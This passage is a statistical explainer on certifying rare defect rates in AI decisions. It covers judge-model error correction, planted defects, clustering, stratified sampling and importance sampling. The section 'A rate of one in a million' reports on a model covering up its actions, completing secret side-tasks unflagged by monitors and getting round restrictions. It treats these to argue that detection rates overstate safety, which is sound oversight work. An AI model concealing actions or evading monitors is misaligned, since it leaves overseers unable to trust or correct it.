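Here *a* is the flagged rate, and *M* and *R* are the numbers of known defects and known sound decisions used to measure the inspection. The sensitivity term contains *p̂*², so it almost vanishes when defects are rare, but the specificity term does not vanish. Suppose the lender measured sensitivity on 100 known defects and specificity on 1,000 known sound decisions. The 95% interval would then extend about 0.77 percentage points either side of the estimate, compared with 0.25 if both were known exactly, and nearly all the extra width would come from specificity. Reducing the specificity term to the size of ordinary sampling error would take about 9,000 known sound decisions.

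People who use language models as judges have recently taken up the same formula. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with prediction-powered inference, in which humans check a random subset of the cases. The method takes the judge's average minus the humans' average on that subset, and subtracts this difference from the judge's average on the rest. A refined version, PPI++, also gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. In simulations with judges that were right 60% of the time, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times wider than those from PPI++. On real data about which of two chatbots people preferred, with humans checking a tenth of the cases, Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide on average, and PPI++ intervals 27 to 30.

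These results don't transfer easily to rare defects, because the lowest rate in the simulations was 10%. At a rate of 0.1%, a random subset of 200 decisions contains no defect 82% of the time. Prediction-powered inference estimates the judge's misses only from that subset. If human checks of *m* decisions find no misses, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/*m* on the rate of missed defects. To certify a 0.1% limit this way, the lender would need about 3,000 human checks, as many as without a judge.

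Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, address the shortage of human checks differently, by estimating the failure rate and the judge's error rates together. They restrict the error rates to ranges that are plausible given the human-checked cases. This lowered the average squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped cases by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest where human labels were scarce. The method introduces some bias, which may be worth accepting when comparing models, but a certificate needs protection against underestimating the failure rate, which a smaller average error doesn't provide.

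These corrections all depend on having measured the judge on the right model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when an evaluator measures a judge once and reuses the result. On biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but a judge from Mistral was far worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. With one shared set of error rates, the Rogan-Gladen estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind. Measuring the judge separately for each model removed this false confidence, but the interval was more than 100 points wide. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the gap.

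Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) for each model, together with Youden's J, which is Se + Sp − 1. A J near zero means that the judge does little better than guessing. When defects are rare, even a judge with a respectable J can raise more false alarms than it finds real defects. The lender's inspection has a J of 0.595, higher than most of the judges in Fiedler's study, but its false alarms outnumber its real finds by eight to one.

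### Measuring sensitivity

To measure sensitivity, the lender needs a supply of known defects, and a random sample of decisions from a good model will contain hardly any. Cameron describes the same difficulty with disease, where a test's sensitivity can't be measured in a population with no infected animals. He prefers to study an infected population elsewhere or to infect animals on purpose. Results from less similar populations come next, and expert opinion is a last resort. He adds that reviewers are unlikely to accept an expert's claim of 100% sensitivity without hard questioning.

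The lender could use an older model with a known bias towards formal letters, or instruct the current model to favour them. It would mix the resulting decisions with ordinary ones, without telling inspectors which are which, and count how many of these decisions the inspectors flag. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly planted secret preferences in a model's instructions, but they counted biases rather than individual decisions.

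The count from such a trial is itself uncertain, and the sample size has to allow for that. A simple and cautious way is to split the permitted 5% error. Half goes to a lower confidence limit for sensitivity, and half to the clean sample. For a 0.1% limit, with confirmation of every flag, this gives:

| Planted defects caught | Lower limit for sensitivity | Clean inspections needed |
|---|---|---|
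| 6 of 10 | 26% | about 14,100 |
| 60 of 100 | 50% | about 7,400 |
| 600 of 1,000 | 57% | about 6,500 |

The observed sensitivity is 60% in every row. Increasing the number of planted defects from ten to a hundred almost halves the number of inspections, but increasing it to a thousand reduces inspections only a little further. Johnson, Su, Gardner and Christensen (2004) offer a Bayesian alternative for disease surveys, in which the vet describes sensitivity and specificity with prior distributions instead of fixed values.

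The greater danger is that planted defects are easier to catch than natural ones. An instruction to favour formal letters may affect decisions strongly and obviously, whereas a bias picked up in training may matter only in close cases. People also plant the kinds of defect they already know about. Suppose an inspection catches 90% of one kind of defect and 10% of another. If the lender plants equal numbers of each, it will measure a sensitivity of 50% and calculate that a 0.1% limit needs about 6,000 clean inspections. If nine in ten natural defects are of the harder kind, the true sensitivity is 18% and the limit needs about 16,600. The lender can protect itself by using the lowest sensitivity it measured for any kind of defect, but it will have no measurement for the kinds nobody planted.

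Using natural defects that people have already found doesn't fully solve this, because it leaves out the defects people can't find, but it does show how large the gaps can be. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined an assistant that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language model scored each test conversation, and an automatic check decided whether it passed. Human reviewers then read the full transcripts. In one batch, they found nine recurring problems, of which the automatic check had caught two. In another, they confirmed 23 defects in 100 conversations, and the check had flagged none.

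The problems the check missed mostly involved several turns of conversation. In one scenario, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the assistant to confirm the order anyway. An inspector has to compare the allergy with items added earlier to judge the reply. The check did better on faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language.

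Much of the failure came from the scoring form and the pass/fail rule rather than from the judge's ability to notice problems. The judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the cart or with confirming the order, and the judge filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because its scoring form had no suitable category. The check also ignored the scores, because its designers had set it to fail a conversation only when the assistant crashed, didn't respond or broke a few fixed rules. A sample-size formula should therefore use the sensitivity of the whole procedure, including the form and the rule that turns a note into a flag. Measuring the judge alone would have given a much higher and misleading figure.

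Zhang and colleagues studied one product, using test conversations that over-represented hard cases, and the defects were service faults rather than bad reasons. Their figures won't apply to a loan model, but they show how easily a bound can be lost. For the check that caught two of nine problems, the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 6% to 55%. If the lower end applied to individual loan decisions, supporting a 0.1% limit would take about 58,600 clean inspections. For the check that caught none of 23, the lower end is zero, so no number of clean inspections would be enough. The Rogan-Gladen formula doesn't help, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it gives zero at best when nothing is flagged, whatever the true rate.

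Human reviewers miss defects too. When two people independently labelled 80 of the conversations, one flagged 15 and the other nine, with eight in common. Seven of their eight disagreements were over real defects that one of them had missed. A lender that measures its judge model against a single human reviewer will overestimate the judge's sensitivity if both miss the same defects.

### A rate of one in a million

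In April 2026, Anthropic published a figure that looks like a very strict bound on how often a model covers up something it has done. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that automated monitoring of early versions of the model, which the company was then using widely in-house, "surfaced clear instances of cover ups at a rate below one in a million" transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The monitoring found no clear cases in the final version.

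As worded, this figure is a rate of detections, and a reader can't treat it as an upper limit on cover-ups without knowing the monitor's sensitivity. If the monitor found one cover-up per million transcripts and its sensitivity was 60%, the true rate would be about 1.7 per million. At 20% sensitivity it would be five per million, and at 1% it would be 100 per million. The figure also counts only "clear" cases, and leaving out ambiguous ones reduces both false alarms and sensitivity.

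Cover-ups are probably harder to catch than most defects, because a model that hides an action is also hiding it from the monitor. Anthropic reports in the same document that an early version was better than its predecessor at completing secret side-tasks without a monitor flagging them. It qualifies several other rates similarly. For example, it reports that attempts to get round restrictions appeared in less than 0.01% of completions "according to our automated offline pipeline". It also says that a 24-hour round of testing before internal release missed the most concerning behaviour, partly because finding rare behaviour takes many transcripts.

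To turn the figure into a bound, an outsider would need the number of transcripts monitored and the number of cover-ups found. "Below one in a million" could mean none in one million or 20 in 50 million, which support different bounds. The outsider would also need a lower limit on the monitor's sensitivity to cover-ups specifically. Checking unflagged transcripts at random would take about three million careful inspections to rule out a rate of one in a million, so planted cases are the practical option. Engineers could have a model carry out and conceal forbidden actions during realistic coding work, add the transcripts to the monitor's normal stream, and count how many end up as confirmed cover-ups.

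Such a trial has to test the whole chain, for the same reason as with the coffee orders. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion document, has a section on evaluating the company's offline monitoring. Three days after publication, Anthropic corrected a passage about a different monitor, used during training, to make clear that the people trying to defeat it had tested one key component and not the full system.

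In an invented example, the monitor finds two confirmed cover-ups in three million transcripts, a detection rate of 0.67 per million. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error, the upper limit on the detectable rate is 2.4 per million. The monitor also catches 60 of 100 planted cover-ups, so its sensitivity is at least 50%, allowing another 2.5% chance of error. Dividing the upper limit by this sensitivity gives a limit of about 4.8 cover-ups per million transcripts, or roughly one in 200,000. This limit is seven times the detection rate, and it holds only if the monitor catches natural cover-ups at least as often as planted ones.

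## How should inspections be spread over prompts, repeated samples and subgroups?

Even if the inspector never makes a mistake, the bound that 3,000 clean results support depends on how the inspections are spread. If the results come from 3,000 applications drawn at random from the lender's log, the wrong-reason rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. If they come from 300 applications run ten times each, the bound is between 0.1% and 1%. If they come from one application run 3,000 times, they give almost no information about the other 99,999. A sample that concentrates on one kind of loan also gives a weaker bound for the lot as a whole.

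### One prompt or all the traffic

A language model's output varies from run to run, so each application has its own wrong-reason rate, the share of runs in which the model would decide that application for a bad reason. The traffic average is the mean of these rates over the applications customers send. An individual application's rate and the traffic average can behave very differently under further testing.

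Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark. With five answers per prompt, 7.50% of the answers were unsafe, and 771 prompts had at least one unsafe answer. With 150 answers per prompt, 7.54% of the answers were unsafe, but 1,554 prompts had at least one. The extra answers helped find prompts that sometimes fail, but they hardly changed the estimate of the average. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that, with 10,000 answers per query, the share of queries with a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.6% to 74.0%.

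The lender's 1% limit applies to the average over all traffic. A limit for one fixed prompt makes sense only if that prompt matters by itself, for example because a broker attaches the same standard letter to thousands of applications. 299 clean runs of such a prompt are enough to certify a 1% limit for that prompt only.

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) propose a statistical model that separates accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the broader population of similar questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, estimates for the broader population need wider confidence intervals because they must allow for the choice of questions. A developer who repeatedly runs a model on 500 invented loan applications can learn its average result on those 500 almost exactly and still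 know little about how it would treat the lender's customers.

### What a repeated run is worth

Suppose an inspector draws *k* applications and runs each one *m* times. Two runs of the same application tend to agree, and the intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. It equals the variance of the applications' individual failure rates divided by *p*(1 − *p*). It is 0 if every application has the same failure rate, and 1 if some applications always fail and the rest never do.

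The number of defects in *m* runs of one application has variance *mp*(1 − *p*) from the runs themselves, plus ρ*p*(1 − *p*) for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of runs. Adding them gives

*mp*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and dividing the total number of runs by it gives the effective sample size. With ρ = 0.3 and ten runs for each of 300 applications, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 3,000 runs give an estimate about as precise as running 811 applications once each. The table shows the effective sample size of 3,000 runs under other arrangements.

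| Applications × runs each | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 × 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 × 3 | 2,500 | 1,875 | 1,250 |
| 300 × 10 | 1,579 | 811 | 411 |
| 30 × 100 | 275 | 98 | 43 |

The effective sample size can't exceed *k*/ρ, however many times the inspector runs each application. For 300 applications and ρ = 0.3, the limit is 1,000.

Correlations of this size are realistic, at least for right and wrong answers. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran AI agents up to 64 times per question on two benchmarks and measured values of ρ from 0.30 to 0.77. They also show why new questions are the better purchase. If σ_b² is the variance between questions and σ_w² the variance between runs of one question, an average over *n* questions with *T* runs each has variance

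σ_b²/*n* + σ_w²/(*nT*)

With a fixed budget of *nT* runs, the second term is constant, so only increasing *n*, the number of questions, reduces the variance. In their example of 400 runs, 100 questions run four times each give a standard error 68% lower than ten questions run 40 times each. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a different statistic and recommends one response per prompt. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested a policy of repeating every call three times on a multiple-choice benchmark. The policy's error was 1.6 to 2.4 times that of a design that used new questions first and, when those ran out, new wordings.

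Repeats are useful when prompts are scarce. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates that if question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a second answer to every question cuts the variance by a third, and more answers can cut it by at most two thirds in total. A single inspection may also require repeats. The test of whether tone affects one application needs 120 runs, but it produces one result, so the lender should count it as one.

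Groups of similar prompts cause the same problem as repeats. Reading tests often ask several questions about each passage, and Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on one such test, DROP. The test was about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions. For the lender, the groups might be applications from one broker, or 50 synthetic letters that a language model wrote from one template.

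Similarity within groups requires no adjustment if the inspector draws individual decisions at random from the whole log. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, notes, citing the econometrics literature, that the need to adjust for clusters depends on how researchers draw the sample and that correlation alone doesn't make an adjustment necessary. If the inspector picks ten brokers and then 30 applications from each, the sample is clustered. The zero-failure formula applies unchanged to 300 applications drawn at random from all brokers.

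### When no defect turns up

The design effect describes the variance of an estimate, which is only loosely related to the probability of a completely clean sample, the quantity a zero-failure plan depends on. For a 1% limit with ten runs per application and ρ = 0.3, multiplying 299 runs by the design effect of 3.7 gives 1,107 runs, or 111 applications. The number actually needed depends on how failures are spread across applications, even when the average rate is fixed at 1% and ρ at 0.3. If a few applications fail every time and all the others fail occasionally, 41 applications are enough. If about 3% of applications fail in roughly three runs out of ten and the others never fail, 93 are needed.

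So the design effect is conservative in this example, provided ρ really is 0.3. If ρ is 1, a model at the limit passes the 111-application plan 33% of the time instead of 5%.

A clean sample can't show which value of ρ is right, because estimating ρ means comparing the variation between applications with the variation between runs, and a clean sample has neither. The usual correction for clusters, which Miller recommends, fails in the same way as the textbook interval, because it gives a standard error of zero when every result is the same. Small samples can be a problem even when results vary. In simulations with clustered questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that intervals based on clustered standard errors were too narrow in small samples. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage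 at every sample size.

A safer rule does without ρ. Let *P* be the individual rate of a randomly drawn application, so that the average of *P* is *p*. That application gives *m* clean runs with probability (1 − *P*)ᵐ. Since 1 − *P* is between 0 and 1, raising it to a power can't make it larger:

(1 − *P*)ᵐ ≤ 1 − *P*

The right-hand side averages 1 − *p* over all applications, so the probability that *k* independently drawn applications all give clean results is at most (1 − *p*)ᵏ. This is the original zero-failure formula, with distinct applications in place of runs.

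The worst case is a model that always fails on some applications and never on the rest. The first run on an application then shows whether the model fails on it, and the other nine add no information. To cover this case, the lender needs about 3/*p*₁ distinct applications, or 299 for a 1% limit and 2,995 for 0.1%. Extra runs can only raise the chance of catching a bad model, but the lender can't claim a stricter bound for them without evidence about ρ. A bias towards formal letters could plausibly come close to the worst case, since it might determine the outcome of the same borderline applications on every run and have no effect on the clear ones.

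### Cluster surveys in public health

Health researchers often have good reason to sample in clusters, because reaching a village costs far more than visiting another household there. Hedt-Gauthier, Mitsunaga and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling*, designed checks on household records kept by community health workers in Rwanda. The checks were meant to pass an area with errors in 5% of its records and fail one with errors in 25%, with a 10% risk of the wrong result in each case. If supervisors could draw households at random from the whole area, they would need 20, and the area would fail if three or more had errors in their records.

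The researchers instead sampled health workers first and then households from each worker's list. They assumed that workers' error rates follow a Beta distribution whose spread depends on ρ, and searched for the smallest samples that kept both risks under 10%. The table shows some of the designs for ρ = 0.1 and their costs, assuming each worker adds $500 and each household $10.

| Workers | Households each | Total households | Area fails at | Cost |
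|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 3 errors | $10,200 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 4 errors | $4,770 |
| 4 | 9 | 36 | 5 errors | $2,360 |
| 3 | 15 | 45 | 6 errors | $1,950 |
| 2 | 68 | 136 | 17 errors | $2,360 |

The last design is impossible in practice, because each worker looks after only 40 to 60 households. The number of clusters, here workers, must also be at least ρ times the sample size needed without clustering, however many households are sampled per worker. At ρ = 0.2, that minimum is four workers. By the same reasoning, a lender with a 0.1% limit and ρ = 0.3 would need at least about 900 applications, even with unlimited runs of each.

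The lender has less reason to inspect several decisions per application. Taking another application from the log usually takes no more effort than rerunning an old one, so one inspection per application is the natural design. Checking several decisions about the same case might save time where an expert has to spend an hour reading a long case file first.

All these designs depend on a guess at ρ. If the four-worker design assumes 0.1 and the truth is 0.2, the risk of passing a bad area rises from about 9% to about 14%. With nine workers, it rises only to about 11%. Estimating ρ from the survey afterwards doesn't work well. In simulated four-worker surveys of areas with a 5% error rate and a true ρ of 0.1, the average estimate was 0.036. In 27% of those surveys, the supervisors would have found no errors and so could not have estimated ρ.

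The guess matters most when the rates of interest are close to zero or one. Hund, Bedrick and Pagano (2015), in *Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys*, compared three methods that describe clustering differently. Two keep ρ constant whatever the average rate, and the third keeps the standard deviation between clusters constant. The choice of method made little difference for distinguishing 55% vaccination coverage from 70%. For distinguishing 90% from 95%, with ten children per cluster, the required sample ranged from 370 to 550 children, depending on the method and on the coverage level used to match the two measures, compared with 187 for a simple random sample. In the vaccination surveys they examined, both measures fell as coverage rose. A value of ρ that Mustahsan and colleagues measured for ordinary accuracy is therefore a poor guide to ρ at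 a wrong-reason rate of 0.1%.

Correlation can also extend across clusters. In *Cluster designs to assess the prevalence of acute malnutrition*, Olives, Pagano and colleagues (2009) simulated surveys of 67 clusters with three children each, a design meant to rarely pass an area where 10% of children are malnourished. A strong correlation of 0.25 within clusters raised the risk of passing such an area from 5% to 10%. When children in different clusters were correlated as well, a correlation of only 0.05 raised it to 39%. The lender would face a similar problem if all 299 inspected decisions came from one afternoon when a temporary instruction to the model affected every application, and can avoid it by sampling from the whole quarter.

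Judges are another source of shared error. In a safety test that Messing analysed, the choice of judge model accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. If one judge inspects every application, its mistakes don't average out as the number of applications grows.

### Subgroups in proportion to traffic

So far the inspector has drawn from the log as a whole. In a stratified sample, the inspector first divides the log into subgroups, or strata, such as mortgages, car loans and business loans, and then draws a set number from each. If stratum *h* holds a share *W*ₕ of the traffic and has a wrong-reason rate *p*ₕ, the overall rate is

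*p* = Σ *W*ₕ*p*ₕ

Under proportional allocation, stratum *h* receives *nW*ₕ of the *n* inspections. The probability that all of them are clean is the product of (1 − *p*ₕ) raised to the power *nW*ₕ, and its logarithm is

*n* Σ *W*ₕ ln(1 − *p*ₕ) ≤ *n* ln(1 − Σ *W*ₕ*p*ₕ) = *n* ln(1 − *p*)

The inequality holds because the logarithm curves downwards, so the average of several logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average. A stratified sample is therefore clean with probability at most (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and 299 clean inspections still certify a 1% limit. Where *nW*ₕ isn't a whole number, the lender should round up. Plans that allow a few defects also keep their guarantee, as long as the number of defects expected at the limit exceeds the acceptance number by at least one. This follows from a theorem Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1956.

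If all strata have the same defect rate, stratifying gains nothing. If the defects are concentrated in some strata, stratifying makes a bad model a little more likely to fail. Suppose the overall rate is 1% because business loans, a tenth of the traffic, have a rate of 10%. With 300 inspections, 30 of them on business loans, the model passes 4.2% of the time, compared with 4.9% for a simple random sample. The gain is larger if the defects are confined to 2% of the traffic and affect half of the decisions there. The model then passes 1.6% of the time.

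### Unequal samples

Things change when the sample over-represents some strata. When defects are rare, the probability of a clean sample is approximately exp(−Σ *n*ₕ*p*ₕ), where *n*ₕ is the number of inspections in stratum *h*. The rates that remain plausible at 95% confidence after a clean result are those for which

Σ *n*ₕ*p*ₕ ≤ 3

The bound is the largest overall rate, Σ *W*ₕ*p*ₕ, that this condition allows. The worst case puts all the defects in the stratum with the most traffic per inspection, which gives

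*p* ≤ 3 × max(*W*ₕ/*n*ₕ)

Suppose business loans are 1% of the traffic and personal loans 99%, and the inspector examines 1,500 of each without finding a defect. For personal loans, the ratio of traffic share to inspections is 0.99/1,500, and three times that gives a bound of about 0.2% on the overall rate. Proportional allocation of the same 3,000 inspections would have given a bound of 0.1%. A lender who pools the results from the equal samples and reports 3/3,000 is therefore reporting a bound half as large as the sample supports.

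Leaving out a stratum is worse. If the inspector examines no business loans, they could all be defective, so the overall bound can't fall below 1% however many personal loans pass. The shares also have to match the lot the certificate covers, so a bound calculated from last year's mix of loans may not apply to this quarter's.

The combined bound is much tighter than the average of separate bounds for each stratum. Suppose ten strata each hold a tenth of the traffic and each produces 300 clean inspections. The separate bounds are all 1%, and so is their average. But if the true rates in all ten strata were near 1%, 3,000 clean inspections would be very unlikely. The combined formula gives a bound of 3 × 0.1/300, or 0.1%.

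### Separate certificates for subgroups

Stratifying therefore offers little for a single overall certificate. It mainly helps to support separate limits for groups where a bad reason would do more harm or where the model may behave differently. Differences between groups can be large. In *Lie to Me* (2026), reasoning models acknowledged the planted hint that had influenced them in 69.7% of cases overall, but in 79.4% of cases for hints about unauthorised information and 35.5% for hints based on consistency.

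An overall sample provides little evidence about small groups. If business loans make up 1% of the traffic, a random sample of 2,995 decisions will include about 30 of them. If all 2,995 decisions are clean, the overall rate is below 0.1%, but the rate for business loans could still be 9%. As with the supplier's 40 customers, setting a separate limit for business loans requires a full sample of them.

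The cost of ten such certificates depends on what the lender intends to claim.

| Claim | Clean inspections, 1% limit | Clean inspections, 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rate is below the limit | 299 | 2,995 |
| All ten subgroups are below the limit, claimed only if all ten pass | 2,990 | 29,950 |
| Any subgroup that passes is below the limit, with a correction for ten claims | 5,280 | 52,960 |

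The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error by the number of claims. With ten subgroups, each is allowed a 0.5% risk of error, so a 1% limit takes 528 clean inspections per subgroup instead of 299. Without the correction, ten subgroups exactly at the limit would produce at least one false certificate 40% of the time, as would ten resubmitted versions of a bad model. The correction keeps that chance at or below 5%.

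A lender who makes only the joint claim doesn't need the correction. If one subgroup is at the limit, it passes its own inspection at most 5% of the time, so all ten can't pass together more often than that. But if one subgroup fails, the lender has to abandon the whole claim, and a new claim about only the nine that passed would need the correction.

The joint claim is also hard to establish for a good model. If the true defect rate is 0.1% in every subgroup, a model has only a 5% chance of completing 2,990 inspections without a defect. Inspecting 628 decisions per subgroup and allowing up to two defects in each raises the chance of passing in all ten subgroups to about 77%, but requires 6,280 inspections in total.

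### Where to put extra inspections

Survey statisticians often use a different rule, Neyman allocation, which makes an estimate as precise as possible for a given number of inspections. It samples each stratum in proportion to *N*ₕ*S*ₕ, where *N*ₕ is the stratum's size and *S*ₕ is the standard deviation within it (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026, *TS-Neyman*). For defects, *S*ₕ is about √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)), where *p*ₕ is the stratum's defect rate, so strata with defect rates closer to 50% receive more inspections for their size.

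Suppose a tenth of loan applications include a long personal letter, and the model decides 4% of these for bad reasons, compared with 0.1% of the others. Neyman allocation would put 41% of the inspections into the applications with letters. It would then estimate the overall rate of 0.49% as precisely as proportional allocation would with twice as many inspections.

Gains are usually smaller when strata differ less. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, grouped GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice benchmark by the model's reported confidence and simulated audits of 200 answers. The typical error was 2.41 percentage points under Neyman allocation, 2.46 under proportional allocation and 4.56 under equal allocation, which samples the same number of answers from each group. By the standard formula, a simple random sample would have had an error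 of about 2.8 points, so equal allocation was worse than not stratifying. Equal allocation can also do better than simple random sampling. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), equal and proportional allocation both had about 91% of the squared error of simple random sampling, and an approximate Neyman rule had about 84%.

Neyman allocation requires the standard deviations in advance, and a small pilot study is an unreliable way to estimate them when defects are rare. In the example with letters, a pilot of 100 applications without letters finds no defect 90% of the time. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the formula assigns no further inspections to these applications, which make up 90% of the traffic. Morikawa and colleagues found that rules relying on sparse pilots could raise the squared error more than tenfold. Their alternative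 repeatedly draws a plausible variance for each stratum and makes the next inspection where it would help most under those draws, so a stratum with few results still gets inspected. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a related finding that noise from a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less efficient than a balanced split.

For a zero-failure certificate, the lender should stay with proportional allocation even if the standard deviations are known. Proportional allocation gives every stratum the same ratio of traffic to inspections, which makes the largest ratio as small as possible. Under the Neyman split in the example, the bound from a sample with no failures would be about 50% higher than the bound from a proportional sample of the same size.

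A lender can weight defects by the harm they do. If a bad reason in a business loan does ten times as much damage as one in a personal loan, each business-loan defect counts as ten, and the bound on the weighted rate is 3 times the largest value of *v*ₕ*W*ₕ/*n*ₕ, where *v*ₕ is the weight. The best split makes *n*ₕ proportional to *v*ₕ*W*ₕ. If business loans are 1% of the traffic, they would receive about 275 of 3,000 inspections instead of 30.

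Starting with a proportional sample and adding to it is often simpler. The 2,995 inspections for a 0.1% overall limit include about 30 business loans. Drawing another 269 at random from the remaining business loans brings that group to 299. If all 3,264 inspections are clean, the lender can certify limits of 0.1% overall and 1% for business loans. The additions don't weaken the overall bound, since no stratum loses any inspections.

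## Can the search concentrate on suspicious decisions and still bound the overall rate?

An inspector who draws decisions at random from a good model's log spends nearly all the time on sound ones. Importance sampling lets the inspector concentrate on decisions where trouble seems likely, such as borderline applications with unusual letters. The inspector draws these suspicious decisions more often and gives each of them less weight, so the estimate of the overall rate is still right on average. This can greatly reduce the work needed to estimate how often a model decides for bad reasons. But it doesn't reduce the number of clean inspections needed for a certificate, unless the lender has good evidence that most defects look suspicious.

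### Weighting each result

Suppose a program gives each of the lender's 100,000 decisions a suspicion score, and 10,000 of them score high. An ordinary random sample of 1,000 would include about 100 of these. The inspector instead takes 900 draws from the high-scoring decisions and 100 from the other 90,000. Each result then gets a weight:

weight = probability of the draw under ordinary sampling / probability under the new sampling

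Each draw now picks a given high-scoring decision with probability 0.9/10,000, nine times the ordinary 1/100,000, so that decision's weight is 1/9. It picks a given low-scoring decision with probability 0.1/90,000, a ninth of the ordinary probability, so that decision's weight is 9. To estimate the defect rate, the inspector adds up the weights of the defects found and divides by the number of draws.

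Suppose the model decided 200 applications on tone, and all 200 have high scores. The inspector will find about 18 of them, which gives an estimate of 18 × 1/9 ÷ 1,000, or 0.2%, matching the true rate. An ordinary sample of 1,000 would have included about two. The weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 9,000 ordinary draws.

With only two groups, this is the same as fixing the number of inspections per stratum. Importance sampling also allows a different sampling probability for every decision in the log.

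### Defects that the score misses

Suppose the model also decided 1,000 applications on postcode, and the suspicion score is low for all of them because it is based only on letters and close calls. The true rate is then 1.2%. The inspector's 100 low-scoring draws miss every postcode case 33% of the time. When that happens, the estimate is still about 0.2%, and the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1% to 0.3%. If the draws include one postcode case, its weight of 9 adds 0.9 percentage points to the estimate. The estimate is right on average over many audits, but the lender runs only one, and the estimate from a single audit can be far below the true rate.

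The inspector can't detect this problem from the interval, because it is calculated from the same sample that lacks the heavy cases. If there had been no tone defects either, a sample from a model with a 1% defect rate would have contained no defects in a third of audits, compared with fewer than one in 20,000 audits for a thousand ordinary draws.

Drawing some decisions uniformly at random from the whole log limits how large the weights can get. If these make up a share α of the draws, each decision is at least α times as likely to be drawn as it would be under uniform sampling, so no weight can exceed 1/α. The table compares three ways of drawing 1,000 decisions.

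| Sampling | Largest weight | Precision on the tone defects (ordinary = 1) | Chance of missing every postcode defect | 95% bound if all 1,000 are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random draws | 1 | 1 | under 0.01% | 0.3% |
| 900 high-scoring, 100 others | 9 | about 9 | 33% | 2.7% |
| Half by the rule above, half ordinary | 1.8 | about 5 | 0.4% | 0.54% |

The last column uses the same worst-case rule as for unequal strata, which gives a bound of about 3*w*/*n* after *n* clean draws, where *w* is the largest weight. The weights average 1 over the draws, so *w* is at least 1, and ordinary sampling already has *w* = 1. Without further assumptions, no suspicion score can reduce the number of clean inspections needed for a 1% limit below 299, and the 900/100 split would need 2,695.

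If the lender assumes that at least 80% of all defects have high scores, the same split needs only 40 clean inspections. But if the true figure is 10%, a model with a defect rate at the limit passes that plan two times out of three. The 80% is a claim about the score's sensitivity, so the lender has to support it in the same way as the inspector's sensitivity, with planted defects that may be easier to catch than natural ones.

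### Sampling by score at Pinterest

The image-sharing platform Pinterest has used this kind of sampling every day for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. The chance of drawing item *j* is proportional to

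*C*ⱼ^ν × (*s*ⱼ^γ + ε)

Here *C*ⱼ is the number of views and *s*ⱼ is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The exponents ν and γ, both 1 in production, control how strongly each affects an item's chance of being sampled. The small constant ε keeps that chance above zero for every item. A language model then judges each sampled item against the written policy without using the risk score. Each loan decision counts once, so the lender would need only the risk-score factor.

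In three policy areas, violations were 6 to 11 times as common in these samples as in samples drawn by views alone. In a simulation with 300,000 items, a 0.5% violation rate and 10,000 draws, raising γ from 0 to 1 made the confidence interval 46% narrower, and raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%. At γ = 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few items had very large weights. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that finds enough violations.

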